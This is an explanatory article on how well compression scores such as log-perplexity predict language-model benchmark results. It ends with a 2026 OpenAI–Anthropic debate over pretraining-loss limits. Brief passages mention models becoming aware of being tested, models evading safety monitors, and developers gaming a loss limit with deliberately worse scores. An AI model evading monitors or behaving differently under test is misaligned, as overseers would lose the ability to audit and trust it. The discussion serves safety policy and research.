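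An ability that appears in this way is often called emergent. Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct choice on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability began to rise at about the same point.

A threshold like this makes prediction from weaker models unreliable. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed near chance on the four benchmarks. These results alone would have given no reason to expect the later improvement.

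Developers nevertheless want to predict a large model's scores before paying to train it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did this in two steps. They first used small models to predict how log-perplexity would fall with more parameters and training text. They then converted log-perplexity, L, into an average error rate on benchmarks:

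error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the curve to existing models. For example, with ε = 0.8, k = 4 and γ = 1, a log-perplexity of 3.0 gives an error rate of 60%, 2.5 gives 47%, and 2.0 gives 26%. The second improvement of 0.5 nats lowers the error rate more than the first. Xuyang and colleagues later found a similar curve for code.

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They predicted the largest models' average error over 17 benchmarks from experiments that took one-twentieth of the computation. The predictions were off by 0.05% to 2.94% of the true error rate, depending on the training text.

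Single benchmarks were much harder to predict than the average, where errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. For HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% with one collection of training text and by about 80% with the other two. Even the prediction of the average depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best of the three predictions was off by 10.64% instead of 0.05%.

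### Measuring the code length of answers

Measuring compression on a benchmark's own answers can improve predictions for that benchmark. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu et al., 2024) calls this measure the task loss. The model receives a question followed by the correct answer, and the task loss counts only the bits for the answer.

In one HellaSwag question, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The correct continuation is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again." That text is 42 bytes long, so a model that needs 21 bits to encode it has a task loss of 0.50 bits per byte (BPB).

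Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with four sizes and four amounts of training text. They used them to predict the results of two much larger models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models took less than 1% of the computation used for the large ones. The first step predicts the task loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

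task loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

The second step converts the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is near chance when the task loss is high, rises as the loss falls, and levels off near 100%. Both steps use constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for both models on four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Across all eight, the average error was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and training text, without the task loss, gave an error of more than 30 points.

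General text still worked better than the task loss for some benchmarks. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the error in predicted accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, was 1.9% with log-perplexity on C4, a collection of English web pages, and 11.4% with the task loss. For MMLU, the error was 5.0% with C4 and 0.7% with the task loss. Predictions tended to be worse for benchmarks on which the small models' task loss fluctuated during training.

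The task loss can mislead because it is calculated only from the correct answer. In these tests, a model's answer is the option it encodes in the fewest bits per byte (BPB). Suppose one model needs 0.60 BPB for the correct answer and 0.62 for the best wrong one, so it answers correctly. A second model needs 0.50 for the correct answer but 0.48 for the wrong one, so it answers incorrectly despite its lower task loss.

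Unlike an ordinary compression test, this measure also needs an answer key, and evaluators can't simply switch to new text after a leak.

### How often predictions fail

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the results of Gadre and colleagues on all 46 benchmarks instead of the 17 in the average. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with log-perplexity on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

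This is partly because Gadre and colleagues chose 17 benchmarks on which small models already did clearly better than chance. Some of the remaining benchmarks were probably too hard for small models to show any trend, but a developer who wants to predict a new ability is often interested in those.

The text used to measure log-perplexity can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered English web text, with models trained on another collection, RedPajama. The two groups had the same HellaSwag scores at the same log-perplexity on C4, but the C4 models did much better when the groups were compared at the same log-perplexity on program code. The C4 models probably predicted code badly because they were trained on web text, without being any worse at everyday common sense. On CoQA, a reading test, changing the text used to measure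 log-perplexity reversed which collection looked better.

The details of a benchmark also affect how closely compression follows its scores. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved smoothly in the later DataDecide experiments. The two projects differed in model design and the number of answer choices, among other things.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy without using compression. It fits a simple power law that relates the logarithm of accuracy to training computation, with the ratio of training tokens to parameters held fixed. If this works broadly, developers may not need log-perplexity to forecast scores. The method would not help an outsider compare finished models whose training computation is secret.

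Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that log-perplexity is a good guide to ability when comparing model designs trained on the same data, though they accept that scores on many tasks change irregularly with size. They rely on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models with equal log-perplexity had equal abilities even when their size, architecture or tokenizer differed. The tokenizer finding is hard to reconcile with the weak link between BPB and task scores that Schaeffer and Koyejo found among models differing mainly in their tokenizers.

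## Why equal compression can hide different abilities

Schaeffer and Koyejo found a weak link between bits per byte (BPB) and task scores. The link is weak partly because a compression score counts every bit needed to encode a correct answer, while a multiple-choice score depends only on whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other options.

### Three costs in one answer

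Schaeffer and Koyejo split the code length of a correct answer into three costs:

code length = cost of answering + cost of choosing + cost of wording

The number of bits for answering depends on the probability that the model continues with one of the options rather than something like "That depends". The number for choosing depends on the share of that probability that goes to the correct option. The number for wording depends on the share of the correct option's probability that goes to the exact words in the answer key. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of the exact answer, so the bits add up to its code length.

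Suppose the options for a question about the capital of Australia are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Each has only one accepted wording, so encoding the choice of wording takes no bits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any of the four options | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Probability of "Canberra" | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Probability of "Sydney" | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Cost of answering | 3 bits | 1 bit |
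| Cost of choosing | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Code length of "Canberra" | 4 bits | 3 bits |

Model B encodes the correct answer, Canberra, in fewer bits than Model A does, but it picks Sydney while Model A picks Canberra. Accuracy depends only on how a model divides its probability among the options, not on how much total probability it gives them.

Most of the bits in a correct answer can go to giving any of the listed options, with the rest going to choosing the correct one. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated both parts on MMLU for an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens. The correct answers average 44.3 bytes and take about 135 bits, 95.5 for giving one of the options and 40.0 for choosing the correct one. If the model guessed evenly among the four options, choosing would take only 2 bits. Choosing takes 40.0 because each token needs about 15 bits, so the option with the fewest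 tokens gets by far the highest probability, and that option is usually wrong. A vocabulary of about a million tokens adds 27.8 bits, 20.0 of them for giving one of the options, while accuracy stays at chance.

When the untrained models answered MMLU with a letter, their bits per byte (BPB) ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 depending on the vocabulary. Accuracy was 22.95% with every vocabulary, because the models always picked the first option.

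### Trained models with different tokenizers

Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested trained models from TokEval, a collection Meister released in 2026. It includes one 24-layer network trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' scores with their BPB on the benchmark's own problems and reference answers. If better compression meant better results, the correlations would be close to −1.

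| Benchmark | Task | Correlation | Strongest correlation the noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Complete Python functions | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | Solve mathematical word problems | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The last column allows for chance differences between training runs, which Schaeffer and Koyejo estimated from configurations that Meister had trained twice. The scores are noisy, since their spread across tokenizers is only 1.2 to 2.4 times the spread between repeated runs. But each correlation is less than half the maximum possible with this much noise, so noise alone doesn't explain why the correlations are low.

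Limisiewicz, another tokenizer researcher, replied that BPB should be measured on held-out text from the pretraining mixture. On such text, its rank correlation with GSM8K scores was −0.65, close to the strongest the noise allows. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that this doesn't show BPB measures mathematical ability, because over the same tokenizers the correlation with BPB on GSM8K's own text was only −0.22. That objection matters less to a developer who only wants a forecast. For that developer, a more practical problem is that the result depends heavily on the text. With BPB on multilingual text, the correlations with BLiMP and MBPP scores were +0.31 and +0.36, so tokenizers with worse compression tended to score better.

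To find out which cost was responsible, Schaeffer and Koyejo used multiple-choice tests, where the costs can be calculated exactly. This isn't possible in GSM8K or HumanEval, because too many different texts count as the same answer. They scored 49 released models, 16 from TokSuite and 33 from TokEval, on four benchmarks. The table shows how much the cost of choosing typically changes when one tokenizer's BPB on the correct answers is 0.100 higher than another's. The cost of answering accounts for the rest of that difference.

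| Benchmark, answers in full | TokSuite, 14 tokenizers | TokEval, 24 tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| HellaSwag | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| GPQA | 0.019 | 0.025 |

Most of the difference in BPB therefore comes from the bits used for answering, which accuracy doesn't measure. The same was true when the models answered with letters. The margin of error includes an even split only for HellaSwag's full answers. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that is better at predicting human writing has an advantage in choosing, even if it doesn't understand the scene. The models picked the correct ending 31% of the time without the preceding passage, compared with 36% with it and 25% by chance.

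The code length for the choice alone should also track accuracy more closely than the full code length does. In TokEval, it clearly did on ARC-Easy, where its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for the full code length. The gap was smaller on HellaSwag (−0.94 and −0.81), and on MMLU the two correlations were about equal (−0.43 and −0.47).

These models all have only about one billion parameters, and they scored at chance when they had to answer with a letter. They also differ mainly in their tokenizers, which affect BPB even before training. The number of bits needed for choosing probably differs far more between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, which would explain why compression follows benchmark scores closely when researchers pool models of many sizes.

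### Why one score can't do both jobs

A better formula can't remove the conflict between measuring prediction and measuring success. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that if a score ignores wording, it can't give its best expected value only to a model whose probabilities match the true distribution of texts.

Suppose that "The answer is 7" and "It is 7" are both correct. Each of two models gives the correct answer a total probability of 0.6, but they divide it differently:

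| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 7" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "It is 7" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the models also agree on the wrong answers, a score that doesn't depend on wording must be the same for both. But if people write exactly as model A predicts, a score that is best only for the true distribution must rank model A above model B. No score can therefore have both properties, and the same argument applies whenever two different texts count as the same answer.

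An evaluator can avoid the conflict by scoring only the choice. The cost of choosing is such a score, and its expected value is best when the model gives each option its true probability. Accuracy is cruder, because it depends only on which option has the highest probability. Even with wording out of the way, then, the model with fewer bits may not be the more accurate one. Here are two invented models on questions with two options:

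| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Probability given to the preferred option | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Average cost of choosing | 0.47 bits | 0.54 bits |

Model B is right more often but uses 6.6 bits for each mistake, compared with 3.3 for model A. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* and find that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. They also prove that if a standard transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, it must get some other sequence wrong despite very low perplexity. The proof doesn't show that such sequences are common in ordinary text.

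### Equal loss with unequal task results

Models that share a tokenizer can also perform differently on tasks even when they compress text equally well. Most of the evidence concerns pretraining loss, a model's log-perplexity on the kind of text it was pretrained on.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial languages whose true probabilities they could calculate. They could therefore train masked language models like BERT until almost no improvement in prediction was possible. They tested the models by training a simple classifier to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from the models' internal representations.

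| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm task results | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities predicted perfectly but gave the worst results, because it lacked the grammatical structure behind those predictions, which the classifier could have used. Larger models also beat smaller ones with the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

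Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to "flatness", which is how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They proved that random noise in ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter solutions once its loss is minimal, and in their experiments the flatter models did better on the tasks. Models trained on real text are not known to get this close to the minimum loss, so the experiments show that the effect can occur but not how large it is in practice.

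In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same ordinary text. One model was trained the usual way, by averaging the adjustments calculated from several batches of text and applying them together. The other was trained with Nexus, which applies the adjustments one after another to a temporary copy of the model, then uses the copy's total change to update the real one. This favours changes that help with several kinds of text at once.

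| | Ordinary training | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on pretraining text | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on a separate private collection | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| MMLU | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The gain is uneven. GSM8K alone accounts for more than half of the rise in the average, and the GPQA score fell. A compression test on the separate collection would have shown some of the improvement, since the loss there fell by 0.012, but such a small drop gives little indication of a 15-point gain on GSM8K. For comparison, another training method, Muon, lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised the average score by only 2.3 points.

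In mixture-of-experts models, a lower loss can come with worse reasoning. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many such models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the number of experts and how many the model used for each token. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss and improved results on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose at first and then fell as the loss continued to improve.

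At the same training loss, models that used more experts per token did better on GSM8K. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that extra experts give a model more room to store facts but leave each expert with less text to learn from. Reasoning accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter. All the models had the same amount of training text, so more text might change the point at which extra experts begin to hurt.

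Other design choices produce smaller exceptions. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on tasks. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters differed by 0.017 in loss, but their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Lower loss usually went with better task results, but the setting with the lowest loss did not always give the best results.

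Du and colleagues found that models trained in the same way reach about the same scores at the same loss. Such exceptions don't overturn that finding, but they show that the relationship between loss and scores can shift when the training method or the model's design changes, and two companies' models usually differ in both.

### What post-training changes

Post-training widens the gap because reinforcement learning rewards successful answers rather than accurate prediction of what people write.

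*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some kinds of reinforcement learning amount to predicting the model's own successful answers. If the model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are correct, training raises the probability of those 4, just as pretraining raises the probability of a web page, and gives the other 12 no weight. The model still learns by prediction, but the text it learns to predict is no longer a sample of what people write.

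Post-training can make ordinary text harder to compress. Suppose people begin a certain kind of reply in two equally common ways. A base model that gives each opening a probability of 1/2 needs 1 bit to encode which one was used. If a grader prefers one of them, post-training might raise its probability to 0.9 and lower the other's to 0.1. The model then earns more reward, but it needs an average of 1.74 bits to encode the opening of a reply written by a person.

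*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in assistants built from Llama 2 and OLMo using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. The assistants had higher perplexity than their base models on web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, recent news and even conversations with chatbots, the kind of text they were meant to produce. Further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap.

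The assistants wrote much more predictable text than their base models. When writing, an assistant gave its preferred next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Of 100 answers to the same question, about 60 contained the same ten-token phrase. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that assistants rely on such fixed phrases to keep long answers coherent. If so, some loss of predictive ability may be unavoidable in a good assistant, though the models tested date from 2024, so it is unclear whether newer methods cause the same loss.

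Post-training methods also differ in their side effects. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), training on worked solutions to mathematics problems lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. These are task scores, so they don't show what happened to compression. Song and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the later stages of training can help preserve what a model learned earlier.

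Evaluators can avoid the damage to the score by testing the base model, but then they miss whatever post-training adds. They miss less when the base model's loss predicts the finished model's results, which it can do well if models receive similar post-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), success rates after training on worked solutions closely followed the pretraining loss across 36 runs. In a related comparison, the loss had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the models' reward at the start of reinforcement learning.

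Whether a base model ever solves a problem in many attempts predicts more directly how well it will do after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that base models with more successes in repeated attempts generally did better after it.

Average code length can understate a model's chances of producing a good answer in repeated attempts. Suppose a model uses 0.1 bits per token more than perfect prediction would. Over 100 tokens the excess is 10 bits, which might suggest that the model needs about 1,000 attempts to produce a good answer. Over 200 tokens, it would suggest about a million. In an experiment in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), repeated attempts succeeded across a range of lengths even though the model's total code length was far from ideal. The model only needs to give good answers enough total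 probability, which it can do while predicting many other texts badly.

### Reasoning before answering

A compression test also requires the model to assign a probability to each next token immediately, whereas a reasoning model answering a question can first write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Suppose a test text contains "17 × 24 = 408", and two base models each give "408" a probability of 1/16. Both need 4 bits to encode it, so their compression scores are identical. After post-training, one model might learn to calculate 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 separately, add the results and check the sum, so that it is right 95% of the time. The other might make mistakes along the way and be right only 40% of the time.

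The same model can score differently on a task depending on how much computation it may use. Nakamura and colleagues had their models write 128 answers to each GSM8K problem and took the most frequent final answer. This raised accuracy without changing any parameters, so each model's loss stayed the same. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's practice problems also raised accuracy. But neither method removed the disadvantage of the models with too many experts, so extra computation doesn't necessarily make up for weaknesses from pretraining.

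### Gains at a fixed perplexity

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimated how much open models gain in ability over time when their base models' perplexity stays the same. The data covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale.

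Ivanov fitted a formula of this kind:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date of the finished model

The constant c, the yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). The gain at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% of the best open models' gain (95% interval 35% to 75%).

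The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' index scores. Ivanov adjusted perplexity for differences between tokenizers and measured it on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The result was nearly the same for all three. Using only one company's models could change it more, but the estimates were still consistent with 52%.

Besides post-training, the release date captures longer reasoning and any pretraining improvement that helps with tasks but not with the test text, like the one from Nexus. Errors in the perplexity measurements could also inflate the yearly gain. If perplexity measures base model quality imperfectly, and newer base models are better, some of their advantage will appear in the formula as an effect of the date.

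Ivanov made the estimate in response to a proposal to slow AI development by limiting perplexity, but doubts that the estimate would apply directly. The leading closed models may have improved at a different rate. A limit would also make post-training and longer reasoning developers' main ways to make progress, so they might improve both faster than in 2025 and 2026.

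## Pretraining loss as a shared yardstick among AI companies

Ivanov was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and called on developers to compare their models by this measure. He conceded that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve and several reasons not to rely on it. Both companies also call the measure "pretraining loss", or just "loss".

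### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the test text has been internal OpenAI code that the company keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

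Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets these numbers as nats per token, and the table converts them on that assumption. The last column gives the probability that would produce the same score if the model assigned it to every token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
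| Model with new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Expected further capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki does not claim to know what the next capabilities will be, and adds that developers may not be testing for them. So far, people have been able to link a score to an ability only after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

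*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central passage. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes out. Pachocki expects today's auditing methods to work less well on stronger models, which will also be more aware of being tested.

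### The acceleration in 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed OpenAI's figures two days later. The figures cover 13 models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

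The difference matters for a limit because getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the slower rate but less than five months at the faster one.

Progress was also uneven, which the slower line doesn't show. GPT-4 scored 0.08 below GPT-3.5, equal to more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and scored about the same, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), although the larger GPT-4.5 had done better in between. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

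Such a steep fall is surprising because the gains from enlarging a model normally shrink as the model grows, as they do on Tan and colleagues' curve. OpenAI must have either increased the scale of its pretraining much faster than before or found better methods, perhaps with help from AI systems. Pachocki thinks that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI would contribute to those discoveries.

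In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI could then apply that research and use computing power it had been unable to put into pretraining before. Five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing.

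If a backlog explains the fall in OpenAI's loss, the fall should slow once the company has caught up. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the fall could continue or steepen. Anthropic's loss curve gives weak support to the backlog explanation. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept declining while OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect a smaller bend in the curve of a company without a two-year delay, but the two companies also differ in many other ways.

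Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training computation instead of dates. If the 2026 models fit the earlier relationship between computation and loss, larger training runs would explain the drop in loss. If their loss was lower than that relationship predicts, better methods would explain the difference, though the chart couldn't show whether people or AI systems had found those methods.

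Tests of finished models don't show the same break. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index both continued on their earlier trends in 2026. In a research note of December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. A benchmark score reflects both, while log-perplexity reflects only the first. OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 would then have improved mainly in the second. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and this one presents the idea as a hypothesis. If it is right, anyone who had followed only OpenAI's loss would have missed most of the company's progress for nearly three years and then overestimated how much the pace changed.

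### Doubts about the measurement

Some critics, including the philosopher Toby Ord, worry that the bend in OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of the test rather than a property of the models. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase calls an artifact possible but unlikely, and a rough calculation supports that view. Suppose the sample had only 100,000 tokens and the loss per token had a standard deviation of 2 nats. The average would then have a standard error of about 0.006, or somewhat more because tokens in the same file resemble one another. An error of that size could hide a difference such as 0.904 versus 0.902, but it could not produce a fall from 0.91 to 0.76. A larger sample would not remove the risk that one company's codebase is unusual.

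Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so they would do better on a test made of code even without improving at anything else. Raschka doesn't doubt the progress, but likewise expects some of the gains from pretraining to come from working out how much code to include. Ivanov replied that when he measured open models, log-perplexity on code correlated strongly with log-perplexity on the two other mixtures of text, and concluded that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

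That reply is only partly convincing. Ivanov's models vary widely in size, and larger models tend to predict everything better. When Tan and colleagues adjusted for size, the correlation between code and news disappeared. Ivanov also found that the correlations between single datasets were not always as strong as those between the three mixtures. A developer that doubled the share of code in its training data could therefore still lower its loss on code without a matching improvement on other text. OpenAI could settle the question for its own models by publishing their scores on text other than code.

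A change of tokenizer may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k, which has about twice the vocabulary, for GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If, for example, o200k splits OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would correspond to 0.938 per new token, and GPT-4o's score of about 0.904 would be an improvement of 3.6% instead of 0.7%. Such a correction would make the period before 2026 look less flat and the bend less sharp. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

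Tokenizers cause a bigger problem between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the log-perplexity per token. Suppose a limit of 0.70 nats per token applied to two companies whose tokens average 4 and 3 bytes of code. The first would reach the limit at 0.25 bits per byte and the second at 0.34, so the second would have to stop with a model that needs a third more bits to compress the same code.

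Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing by bytes removes this distortion. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

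Each company tests on different text, and no adjustment can fix that. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's curve, but Anthropic measures loss on its own codebase. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights. Comparing even the slopes requires care, because the same improvement looks smaller on a codebase full of boilerplate.

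This may be acceptable for tracking progress. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that the most useful information, at first, is how each company's own models change over time. A common limit is more demanding because it requires ranking different companies' latest models against each other.

### Anthropic's objections and counterproposal

Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and it measures the base model without any influence from reinforcement learning. That independence is also its main weakness as a limit, because much of what makes a finished model capable comes later. Kaplan shows this by comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results for four OpenAI models:

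| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Much of the advantage of the reasoning models, o1 and o3, comes from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern with a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

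A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. Loss may still be relevant, though. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher.

Kaplan's two other objections are about how developers would respond to a limit. Developers could change the number by arranging training or formatting the test differently, and they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

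Kaplan proposes tracking three things instead of limiting loss alone: the capabilities of finished models, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; their ability to evade safety monitors; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others, and outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results for models the public can't use. Four days earlier, Don't Worry About the Vase had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

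Pachocki and Kaplan differ over which measurement should carry the most weight, but Pachocki also wants limits to use "other measurements", and Kaplan also wants companies to share their losses. Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities arise mainly from progress in compression, while Kaplan's figures show large gains with almost no such progress. Both can be true of different periods at OpenAI, since the gains up to 2025 came mostly from later training and those of 2026 came with a sharp fall in loss.

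Kaplan's alternatives also have weaknesses. A capability index relies on benchmarks, which leak into training data. Lorica notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while loss has held up well. A model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to reason and how well the tester has set it up. There is also no agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says that a reliable science of alignment does not yet exist.

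### How a limit would change incentives

On most tests, developers have an incentive to make a model look better than it is, but under a minimum permitted loss, a developer close to the limit would benefit from a worse score. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that can never write the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite no matter how capable it is otherwise.

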